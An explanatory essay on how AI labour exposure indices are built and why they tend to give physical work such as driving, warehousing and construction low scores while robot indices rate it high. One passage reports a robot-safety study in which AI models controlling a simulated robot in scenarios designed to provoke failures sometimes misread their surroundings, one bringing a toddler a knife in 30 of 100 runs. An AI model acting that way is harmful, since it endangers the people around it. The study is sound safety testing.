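# Why AI labour exposure indices may miss substitution by embodied systems

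## What exposure indices measure and where physical work fits

An AI exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Economists build these indices, and governments, journalists and career advisers use them to guess which jobs AI will change first. Most recent indices measure exposure to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can read and write text and operate a computer, but they have no body. A high score means that the technology's abilities overlap with the work, not that anyone will necessarily lose a job.

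Construction, driving and warehouse work rank near the bottom of most AI exposure indices, but some of these jobs rank high when the index measures exposure to robotics. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) ranks 774 US occupations this way and places heavy-truck drivers and forklift operators among the twenty most exposed. *What work can robots do?* (2026), an index from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, also puts driving and warehouse jobs high.

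The two kinds of ranking are compatible because they rate different machines. Robots, warehouse vehicles and self-driving cars are embodied systems, meaning that they sense and act in the physical world with some autonomy. A score for language models is therefore not a complete answer to a question about substitution, in which machines do work that an employer used to pay a person to do, rather than help the person do it.

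### Building an index

Nearly every index starts from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks, abilities and activities of some 900 occupations and records how much each of them matters in the job. ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the United Nations' labour agency, describes the usual procedure. The researcher takes an occupation's list of tasks, rates each task against the technology, weights the ratings by the importance of the task, and adds them up. In symbols, with r for a task's rating and w for its weight:

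exposure = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A hypothetical warehouse job shows how much an exposure score depends on which technology is being rated. The example uses a common scale that gives a task 1 if the technology can do it or greatly speed it up, 0.5 if it can do so only with extra tools, and 0 if it cannot.

| Task | Share of hours | Rating for a language model | Rating for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
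| Moving pallets | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Packing orders | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Updating stock records | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Agreeing delivery times with drivers | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

The language-model score is 0.25 and the robot score is 0.70. The worker, the hours and the arithmetic are the same in both.

Some researchers rate abilities instead of tasks. They assess how closely each AI application or robot skill relates to human abilities such as finger dexterity or written comprehension, then weight the abilities by how much each occupation needs them. Sartor and colleagues built their robot ranking this way. Ratings can come from experts, paid survey respondents, patent text, language models that grade the tasks, or records of what people use AI products for.

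Most index makers then rescale the result. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combined five existing indices by converting each one to percentile ranks, and sorted occupations into four groups from "Low" to "Very high". "Low" means lower than other occupations, so a job would stay in that group even if software could do twice as much of it as before, as long as the other occupations' exposure rose with it.

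As BLS notes, all five indices also treat a job as a set of separate parts and ignore how one part may depend on another. A robot score of 0.70 for warehouse workers therefore does not mean that robots could replace seven in ten of them. Robots might replace none if the person who updates the records has to stand beside the pallets to do it.

### From exposure to lost work

An exposure score leads to lost work only if several other conditions hold, and the first is that the machine can do the task in a real workplace. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed how robots perform on industrial, household and navigation tasks, and warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration can prove brittle in deployment. A robot arm that packs identical boxes at a fixed station may fail when the boxes arrive crushed or the lighting changes.

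The machine also has to be cost-competitive, meaning that it can do a task for less than the employer's cost of having a person do the same amount. A robot's cost includes purchase, installation, upkeep and supervision. Sartor and colleagues found that robot exposure is highest in lower-paid jobs, where wages are harder to undercut. Anthropic estimates that robots can perform, mostly in limited settings, physical tasks that take up 34% of US working hours, but that they are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks.

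Even when a technology can do a task, an employer still has to adopt it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers about their use of generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. Anyone with a browser can open this software, whereas a robot needs floor space, an installer and someone who can program and maintain it, so exposure scores are unlikely to predict the spread of robots any better.

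What happens to the worker then depends on demand. Suppose robots halve the labour needed to deliver a parcel. Half of the working hours disappear if the number of parcels stays the same, but none do if cheaper delivery doubles it. The ILO points out that exposure scores omit this demand effect, which has historically contributed to net job growth even as machines took over tasks.

An exposure index usually measures only part of a technology's ability to do a task, and does not measure price or demand. For several language-model indices, raters judged whether the software could cut the time for a task by at least half, a criterion that does not distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces the worker. Sartor and colleagues told their rater, itself a language model, to assume that the robot already had the relevant skill and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation, so they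 call their scores an upper bound on how far physical automation could reach. Indices built from usage records capture some adoption, but only of the products whose records the researchers hold.

A job can also vanish without any machine doing its tasks. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned typebars and aligned keys. Their work disappeared when offices replaced typewriters with personal computers, yet a task-by-task rating of the job's exposure to computers would have been close to zero.

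### Routine work, non-routine work and Moravec's paradox

Long before language models, economists had a theory about which physical work machines would take over. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) examined what computers do in the workplace and classified tasks as manual or cognitive, and as routine or non-routine. Cognitive tasks deal with information. A machine can do routine tasks by following explicit programmed rules, but nobody understands the rules for non-routine tasks well enough to write them down.

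| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Prediction: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others. Prediction: computers make the workers more productive |
| **Manual** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: machines replace much of the labour | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Prediction: little effect either way |

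A task is "routine" in this sense if a programmer can state the rules for doing it, whether or not the work feels dull or easy. Most adults drive through city traffic without much thought, but in 2003 no programmer could state the rules they were following, so driving counted as non-routine.

US data from 1960 to 1998 broadly fitted the theory. From the 1970s labour shifted away from routine tasks, especially in the industries that were computerising fastest. But non-routine manual work fell the most of any category, although the theory gave computers almost no role in that work. On a scale that sets the 1960 average at 50, it had fallen to about 41 by 1998. The fall was steepest in the 1960s, when most of it came from employment moving between industries. Physical work can therefore shrink for reasons that no rating of machines would reflect.

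The paper's most useful idea for understanding robots is that a machine can often do a manual task that seems to need adaptable eyes and hands if the environment is well controlled. The idea appears in a footnote, which credits the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. The paper's example of a routine job is moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Fitting one at the roadside, on whatever car has broken down, would not be routine. The same motion can therefore be routine or non-routine, depending on whether the employer has built a structured environment with predictable objects, layout and events. An O\*NET task description usually includes the motion but not the environment.

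The line between what machines can and cannot do has also moved since 2003. The paper tied it to the need for explicit instructions, but machines that learn from examples do not need written rules. Language models now do legal writing and medical diagnosis. The paper gave truck driving as a case of limited substitution, but today's robot indices rate it as highly exposed.

Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec set out in the 1980s, is the usual reference on which non-routine tasks would be automated first. Tasks people find hard, such as chess or calculus, have proved comparatively easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as grasping a cup or walking across a cluttered room, have proved very hard. Moravec's explanation was that animals evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and fail to notice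 how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and less developed by comparison.

The pattern is still visible, though it is weakening. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at tasks with a four-legged robot that the teams had completed less than a year earlier. The humans were not roboticists, and none of the tasks involved designing the low-level control of the robot's movements. Anthropic's latest models still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely, which a small child can do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that five current models nearly always behaved well when they read about everyday scenarios as text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot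 in the same scenarios. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate does not show how often models would fail in ordinary use. They also report that a general-purpose model has lately beaten purpose-built robot models at handling objects, which would surprise anyone who took Moravec's paradox for a law.

The paradox partly explains why an index of exposure to language models and an index of exposure to robots give nearly opposite rankings. It concerns the order in which machines acquire abilities, so it doesn't support the idea that physical work is permanently out of reach. Employers can also get around it by using a structured environment.

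### Error and silence

A critic who objects to a bricklayer's place at the bottom of an AI exposure index could mean that the index mismeasures exposure to the technology it is meant to cover. The critic could also mean that the index doesn't cover robots, and that readers wrongly take the bricklayer's low score as evidence that the job is safe.

Exposure scores do contain errors. BLS notes that three of its five sources assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier, which is dated for this technology. ILO warns that language models asked to rate tasks may overestimate what they can do. Researchers can check for such errors by testing language models on the tasks, but this would not change the bricklayer's low score, because a language model cannot lay bricks.

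When an index doesn't cover a kind of work, a researcher can check what question its raters answered. Sartor and colleagues observe that physical tasks fall largely outside language-model measures "by construction". Improving the ratings would not bring these tasks in, and a researcher who wanted to cover them would have to rate another technology.

Most makers of exposure indices know that their measures may miss substitution by embodied systems. BLS warns that a "Low" category does not necessarily mean an occupation is safe from future technological change, and that most of its sources deal only with language. But this warning appears in a list of limitations, where a reader who looks up an occupation and finds "Low" may not see it. The think tank EIG (2025) reported that dancers and construction helpers were at the bottom of a widely used AI index and joked that chatbots cannot pirouette,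 which at least tells readers that the index is about chatbots.

Secondary accounts of an exposure index sometimes drop the qualification that it covers only language models (LLMs). In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure of observed exposure based on records of how people use Claude, and reported that 30% of workers scored zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in those records. Fortune (2026) described this group, which includes cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, as holding jobs "requiring physical presence that no LLM can replicate". That is true of LLMs, but The Interview Guys' *These Are the 30% of Jobs AI Can’t Reach in 2026* treated the zero as a limit on AI in general, and added that no robot could reliably diagnose the wiring of an older house this year. That last claim may well be right, but the zero is no evidence for it, because records of chatbot use contain no information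 about what robots can do.

The two charges are not always easy to separate. If an index's makers say it covers automation in general, or "AI" without qualification, its scope includes robots, and leaving them out is an error. A fair verdict therefore depends on the scope the makers claimed as well as on the scores.

Treating a low exposure score as evidence that a job is safe from robots can give the right answer by luck. If robots stay expensive, bricklayers may keep their jobs for decades, but the low score would not have predicted this because it doesn't account for the price of robots.

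## Indices built from expert judgement, abilities and patents

In 2013, the best-known automation index gave high scores to low-paid manual and office work and low scores to most professional work. Roofers and forklift drivers scored high on that index but score low on later AI exposure indices. The scores fell because researchers changed what they rated, from robots and software together to machine learning alone and later to language models, not because machines got worse at physical work.

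### Expert labels for whole occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers and computer-controlled machines, including robots, were to take over each of 702 US occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they used O\*NET descriptions to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if the equipment available at the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They allowed for employers simplifying a task so that a machine could do it.

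To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a numerical description of each one. They argued that three engineering bottlenecks would limit what machines could do for a decade or two: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They used nine O\*NET variables as proxies for these bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation, and the other six included originality, persuasion and caring for others. O\*NET rates most of these variables by level. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly requires a middle level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

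A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine variables related to the labels. It gave every occupation an automatability value f, similar for occupations with similar variables, and converted f to a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives about 0.88. When Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, it scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong, because experts who shared a mistaken view of plumbers would have passed the same test.

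Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7. They thought machines could take over these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", though US employment grew over the first of those decades. They did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost.

### Why dexterity protected so few jobs

Most workers in transport, logistics and factory production came out at high risk, as did a substantial share in services and construction. Manual jobs might have been expected to be fairly safe, since dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck. The averages for the three risk groups, on scales from 0 to 100, show how this happened.

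| O\*NET variable | Low-risk occupations | Medium-risk occupations | High-risk occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |

High-risk occupations need slightly more dexterity than the others. The classifier learned only from the experts' labels, with no built-in assumption that dexterity lowers risk. The safest occupations were distinguished by originality and social skill. Much manual work requires little of either, so it fell into the high-risk group even when it required skilled hands. Surgeons, who need more dexterity than almost anyone, received a risk score of 0.004, and the experts had already labelled them 0.

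Cramped space did separate the medium group from the high one, which is why repair and installation jobs scored lower than factory jobs. Electricians scored 0.15, plumbers 0.35 and car mechanics 0.59. Some other results are hard to defend. Hand packers scored 0.38, well below machinists at 0.65, although packing is among the more repetitive jobs in the economy.

Frey and Osborne also had a substantive reason to expect robots in manual work. They thought employers could often get round the manipulation bottleneck by structuring the environment. Their example was Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, which solved navigation by sticking bar codes on the floor. They expected prefabrication to do something similar for building work by moving it from irregular sites into factories. They called forklifts and farm vehicles "imminently automatable", but thought cluttered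 homes would remain difficult.

They also cited robot prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year for decades, and forecasts that industrial robots then costing $100,000 to $150,000 would sell for half that within ten years. But they did not use robot prices or wages to calculate the probabilities.

Frey and Osborne's index covers embodied systems, which AI exposure indices are usually criticised for leaving out. It depends on the judgement of a small group of experts about what machines would soon be able to do, and on the assumption that this ability would be enough for substitution.

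### Whole occupations or individual workers

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Researchers who applied their figures to other countries also assumed that an occupation's risk was the same everywhere. They estimated that about 35% of jobs were at risk in Finland and 59% in Germany, a gap that could only come from the countries' different mixes of occupations.

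Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that employers automate tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They started from Frey and Osborne's approach but let the risk vary with the tasks each worker reported in PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. This reduced the share of US jobs at high risk from 47% to 9%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The US share fell so far because most workers, even in supposedly high-risk occupations, also do something that is hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

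Arntz and colleagues arrived at 9% rather than 47% by changing the unit of analysis from the occupation to the worker. They kept the earlier judgements about technology, so the lower figure does not reflect a new assessment of what robots can do. It is the better estimate of how many jobs machines could take over almost entirely, but a poor guide to how much paid work machines could do.

Suppose five forklift drivers each spend a fifth of the day talking to lorry drivers and customers, and self-driving vehicles take over the rest of their work. A worker-by-worker count might put none of the five at high risk, since each does something a vehicle cannot. But the talking adds up to only one full-time job, so the employer may keep only one driver.

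Arntz and colleagues would reply that workers adjust by switching tasks. They cite evidence that earlier computerisation mostly changed the mix of tasks within occupations rather than shifting employment between them. The forklift drivers' prospects then depend on whether the warehouse has other work for four people. Arntz and colleagues did not expect automation to destroy large numbers of jobs, but they expected less qualified workers to bear most of the adjustment costs.

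### Suitability for machine learning

By 2018 researchers had begun to assess machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) separately from other kinds of automation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell built a "suitability for machine learning" score. They had crowd workers rate the work activities in O\*NET against a checklist, then combined the ratings by occupation.

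Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had set out the criteria in *Science* the year before. A task suits machine learning if it has well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of data and clear feedback, and requires no specialised dexterity, physical skill or mobility. Physical demands therefore lower a task's score directly. A warehouse robot may use machine learning to find a box on a shelf, but the need to pick the box up counts against the task.

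According to Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, they found that most occupations include at least some tasks suitable for machine learning, that few could be fully automated with it, and that employers would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit.

### Linking AI applications to abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, rated human abilities instead of tasks. EIG used their AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score as recently as August 2025 to list the most and least exposed occupations. An earlier version, published in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), was based on AI progress between 2010 and 2015, while the 2021 version is forward-looking.

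Felten and colleagues began with ten applications of AI from a list on which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tracked progress in the field: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition, and recognising musical instruments in recordings. Online gig workers then judged how closely each application relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, which range from written comprehension to static strength. Each pair received a relatedness score x between 0 and 1.

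The exposure A of an ability j is the sum of its ten relatedness scores:

Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

The exposure of an occupation k is the average of these ability exposures, weighted by how much the occupation uses each ability:

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Here L is the level of the ability that the occupation requires and I is the ability's importance to the occupation, both from O\*NET. Felten and colleagues divide each by its maximum so that the two count equally. They then rescale the results for 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative score only means that an occupation is below average.

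An example with invented numbers shows what happens to physical work. It includes only two applications and three abilities. The last two columns give each job's weight for the ability, L × I.

| Ability | Image recognition | Language modelling | Ability's exposure | Roofer's weight | Procurement clerk's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Near vision | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
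| Written comprehension | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The roofer scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.46, and the clerk scores 0.86. Suppose a third application, handling objects, has a relatedness of 0.9 to manual dexterity, 0.3 to near vision and 0 to written comprehension. Adding it raises the exposures of manual dexterity and near vision to 1.1 each and leaves written comprehension at 1.0. The roofer's score rises to 1.09 and the clerk's to 1.04, so the roofer is now more exposed, although neither job has changed. An eleventh application would change the real index less, because the other ten would still favour cognitive abilities.

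In the real index, procurement clerks are the seventh most exposed occupation and roofers are among the twenty least exposed. Truck transport and warehousing are among the twenty least exposed industries.

Because the formula takes an average, manual work lowers an occupation's score even when the rest of the job is highly exposed. Before the division by total weights, surgeons had the third-highest exposure, just ahead of physicists. Surgeons use a broad range of abilities, including many physical ones, so after the division they dropped to 387th, slightly below average. Physicists rely mostly on cognitive abilities and stayed well above average, at 61st.

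Felten and colleagues compare surgeons with slaughterers, who need similar dexterity and steadiness of hand. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of AI exposure and slaughterers at the 2nd. The difference comes from cognitive abilities such as reasoning and spotting problems, which matter far more in surgery. The scores do not depend on whether a machine could cut up a carcass.

The choice of applications matters far more than the weight each one gets. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. Telemarketers moved to the top of the ranking, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Removing nine of the ten applications made almost no difference because all ten relate mainly to cognitive and sensory abilities. The 2021 paper also reports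 that the scores hold up under different selections from the list. This supports using the scores to measure exposure to software, but no selection from a list without physical applications could reveal exposure to those applications.

Felten and colleagues deliberately left robots out of their measure. They write that they wanted to isolate AI from technologies such as robotics and autonomous guided vehicles, and they recommend the measure for studies of AI rather than of automation or robotics.

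AI and robotics have since become harder to separate, because learning software now runs many robots. Felten and colleagues count image recognition, which helps a self-driving truck detect the road. In their index, it raises the exposure of the driver's visual abilities but barely changes that of the driver's manual abilities, although the truck must perform both functions to replace the driver. The ability-based method can cover physical work, as the robot ranking by Sartor, Seamans and Thompson shows.

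### Matching patents to job tasks

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), the economist Michael Webb measured how much the text of patents overlaps with the text of O\*NET tasks, rather than asking people what machines can do. He used a program to extract verb-object pairs from the patents for one technology, then extracted the same kind of pairs from the task descriptions. A task scores high if its pairs are common in the patents, and an occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks.

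For example, a patent for a machine that grips and turns metal parts might yield the pairs "grip, part" and "turn, part". These would raise the exposure of a factory job whose tasks include turning parts, but not of a job that consists of interviewing applicants.

Webb scored exposure to robots, software and AI separately, which makes his work unusually useful for comparing them. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he drew about 8,000 verb-noun pairs from 16,400 AI patents. Frequent pairs included "recognize, face", "detect, abnormality" and "predict, prognosis". Such words appear far more often in the task lists of analysts and managers than in those of labourers, so AI exposure was highest in well-paid jobs. Manual work can score high on the robot measure and low on the AI measure.

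Before applying the method to AI, Webb also tested it on industrial robots and software, which had been in use long enough to show effects. Between 1980 and 2010, occupations with high scores for either technology lost employment and wages relative to other occupations. This is better evidence than Frey and Osborne's test, which compared the classifier with the experts' own labels. It is still an association, and cheap imports were also reducing factory employment in those decades.

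The historical test supports the robot score only for the kind of robot in use at the time, mostly programmed machines that repeated a fixed movement at a fixed station in a space the factory had arranged around them. Patents from those decades describe what such machines do, and a score based on how often word pairs occur gives most weight to whatever inventors patented most. Robots that learn to handle unfamiliar objects add little to the count until inventors have filed many patents for them. Some of the relevant patents may also be in the AI collection, since a patent for software that steers a vehicle need not mention a robot.

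Word pairs, like the O\*NET descriptions they are matched with, also leave out most of the environment, and patents do not give the price of the machine. Rerunning the method on recent filings could solve the problem of the patents' age, but information about the environment and price would still be missing.

Overlap between a patent and a task can also mean that the invention helps the worker. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two cases in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They used the text of patents and tasks to build one measure of exposure to labour-saving technology and another of exposure to technology that augments labour. In US administrative data, exposure to labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of both blue-collar and white-collar workers. Exposure to augmenting technology increased the total wages paid to the affected groups, mainly because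 employment rose. A single exposure score would have mixed these opposite effects.

### Cognitive benchmarks and an index based on Moravec's paradox

More recent work still mostly defines AI by what it does with information. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the European labour market from 2008 to 2024. It uses 352 benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems, instead of ten applications. It weights each benchmark by the research attention it receives, and links the benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, then to 108 work tasks and 127 occupations.

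All 14 abilities are cognitive, so better robot hands cannot increase a bricklayer's exposure score. The JRC researchers still found a steep increase in every category of occupation, including manual work, because nearly all jobs involve some searching for information, understanding instructions and solving problems. Elementary occupations, the official category for jobs such as cleaning and labouring, still score lower than high-skilled ones. A cleaner's score in this index has risen because software has improved at the cognitive parts of the job, regardless of any progress in cleaning robots.

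*Who is Afraid of AI?* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ranking, with construction labourers among the occupations least exposed to "current AI technologies". That wording at least limits the result to a type of technology and a date.

Schaal wanted an index that would not go out of date so quickly. He argued that scores based on current abilities soon become obsolete, and set out to measure how automatable a task is in principle. He took his theory from Moravec's paradox and scored more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four factors:

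- **Performance variance (PV):** how much people differ in their ability to do the task. Schaal takes large differences, as in mathematics, as a sign that the skill evolved late and is easier for machines.
- **Tacit knowledge (TK):** how much the task depends on experience that people find hard to put into words.
- **Data abundance (DA):** how much digital training data exists for the task.
- **Algorithmic gap (AG):** how far the human brain is still more efficient than AI at learning or doing it.

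Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on each factor, and Schaal averaged their answers. The exposure of an occupation j is then

Eⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ × 0.25 × (PVᵢ + TKᵢ + DAᵢ + AGᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ

where the weight w is 2 for tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation and 1 for the rest. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The lowest scores went to riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings and oil-field labourers.

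Felten and colleagues left physical work outside the scope of their index, but Schaal included it and predicted that it would be hard to automate. A low score for physical work can therefore count as an error in his index but not in theirs. For example, his theory would suggest a low score for moving a pallet, because most adults do it about equally well and few people write about it. But Kiva's robots were already moving goods around warehouses before 2012, because the company had modified the floor for them.

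Two of the four factors can also change with investment. Companies can record more data on robots handling objects, and engineers can narrow the algorithmic gap, so a score based on these factors is less permanent than Schaal hoped.

Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with an influential rating of exposure to language models, which is a good sign for office tasks but doesn't test physical ones. It correlates negatively with Webb's robot score and with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Schaal takes the poor fit with indices from before language models as a sign of a "paradigm shift" in automation, but a simpler explanation for these two is that both take robots into account. His index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities agree on power-line installers, who are close to the bottom of his ranking and had a probability of only about 0.10 in theirs. They disagree on factory and transport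 work, where structured environments have helped machines most.

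## Indices built from language-model ratings and usage records

Since 2023, most researchers who score jobs for AI exposure have asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, a narrower question than Frey and Osborne's. The question comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19%. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Other researchers have since built indices, employment studies and a US government classification on the paper's labels, so its treatment of physical work affects those too.

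### The halving test

Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 separately labelled tasks using nearly the same rubric. Both were instructed to assume a worker of average skill with the language model, a laptop and any software the task mentions, but no other physical tools.

| Label | When it applies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality | 0 |
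| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can halve the time | 1 |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone cannot, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that could | 0.5 |

Tasks that need image tools have their own label but count as E2. The score β (beta), which most later work uses, is the average value over an occupation's tasks, with O\*NET's core tasks counting double. Eloundou and colleagues also published a lower score that gives E2 tasks no value and a higher one that gives them full value. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

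The instructions give the example of an inspector who adjusts, cleans or repairs defective products. This task gets the label E0 because more than half of it "requires hands or other embodiment". Eloundou and colleagues labelled the activities that clearly needed strength or dexterity, and passed the others to contracted annotators.

The rubric gives a task half a point if a rater can easily imagine a relevant program, even one that nobody has written yet, but gives no credit for a machine already on sale that does the work. This matters because GPT-4 put about 41% of all tasks in the classes that depend on added software or image tools, and 13.5% in the direct class.

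### A forklift operator under the rubric

O\*NET lists nine tasks for *Industrial Truck and Tractor Operators*, who drive forklifts and similar vehicles. The labels below illustrate how the rubric applies to those tasks. They are not the published ratings.

| Task, shortened | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work the levers that lift and stack material | E0 | Hands on controls |
| Drive between loading, processing and storage areas | E0 | Driving |
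| Load and unload pallets and vehicles | E0 | Handling |
| Position the lifting device and secure the load | E0 | Handling |
| Inspect the load and move it around the warehouse | E0 | Moving takes most of the time |
| Weigh materials and record the weight | E2 | Software could fill in the record |
| Clean, lubricate and refuel the vehicle | E0 | Handling |
| Operate stacking, packaging or cutting machines | E0 | Hands on controls |
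| Turn valves and open chutes | E0 | Handling |

With equal task weights, β is 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.06. A stricter rater would also score weighing as E0, since getting a pallet onto the scale takes longer than writing down its weight, and the occupation's β would then be zero.

Raters can assign these zeros without testing anything, most of them from the verbs in the task descriptions alone. If every warehouse in the country bought driverless forklifts next year, the labels would stay the same, because a driverless forklift is not a language model and the imagined worker has no new physical tools. The zeros follow from the definition rather than from measurement, so they do not conflict with the high robot score that Sartor and colleagues gave the same occupation.

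Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations in which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 labelled any task as exposed. They include dishwashers, stonemasons, tyre repairers, slaughterers, short-order cooks, drivers of farm machinery and professional athletes. Drivers of farm machinery and athletes both score zero, although Frey and Osborne expected farm vehicles to drive themselves soon and few people expect robots to replace athletes.

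The zeros are also unusually stable. In 2026 the economists Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico applied the rubric with three newer models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, report that these models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and that their average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. But the models disagreed little about purely physical work, according to Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with handling. The agreement on physical work shows that the models followed the rule about hands, but it doesn't show whether a machine could do the work.

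### The same rule in newer indices

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a careful recent attempt to replace the 2023 scores, keeps the rule and states it more firmly. Seven language models rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs, in a process designed so that anyone can repeat it as AI improves. The prompt describes a modern AI system that can browse the web and use office software but has no sensors or motors. The models must answer E0 if "more than half of the work is inherently physical", and the prompt gives operating machinery as an example.

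Each model first splits a task into two to five steps, then labels the whole task by the steps that take the most time. In one version, the models also receive recent news and research passages about the task. The search terms for the news include "autonomous vehicle", so a model that rates truck driving may well receive an article on driverless trucks, but it must still label the task E0.

Mouchel and colleagues also checked their ratings against a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. An index does well on this check if physical tasks score lower than the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the versions of the new index scored between 0.87 and 0.92, and the 2023 ratings scored 0.82. The check is sensible for a language-model index, but it would also penalise an index that gave forklift operators a high score because of driverless forklifts. Improving an index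 of this type therefore tends to lower the scores of manual work further. Average exposure among the lowest-paid fifth of workers is 0.18 in the 2023 ratings, 0.13 in the new index and 0.09 in a version that they tuned to records of Claude use.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink changed the question as well. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from it, so they asked how easily developers could build a practice environment for each of 17,951 tasks. Language models scored every task from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as whether a computer can check the result and how quickly feedback arrives. With S for the average of the eight scores:

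index = (S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task that averages 5.5 gets 50. However, a physical screen applies first, and any task that needs a body gets 0 whatever its other properties. This screen gave 43.9% of tasks a score of 0. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, cleaners and stonemasons, score zero overall.

The gate makes the new index look more like the old one than it is. The new index's correlation with β is 0.912 across all tasks, but 0.379 among the tasks that pass the gate. Among those tasks, its correlation with the human version of β is −0.102. High correlations between exposure indices often serve as evidence that they are valid, but here a large part of the agreement arises because both indices give zero to tasks that require manual work.

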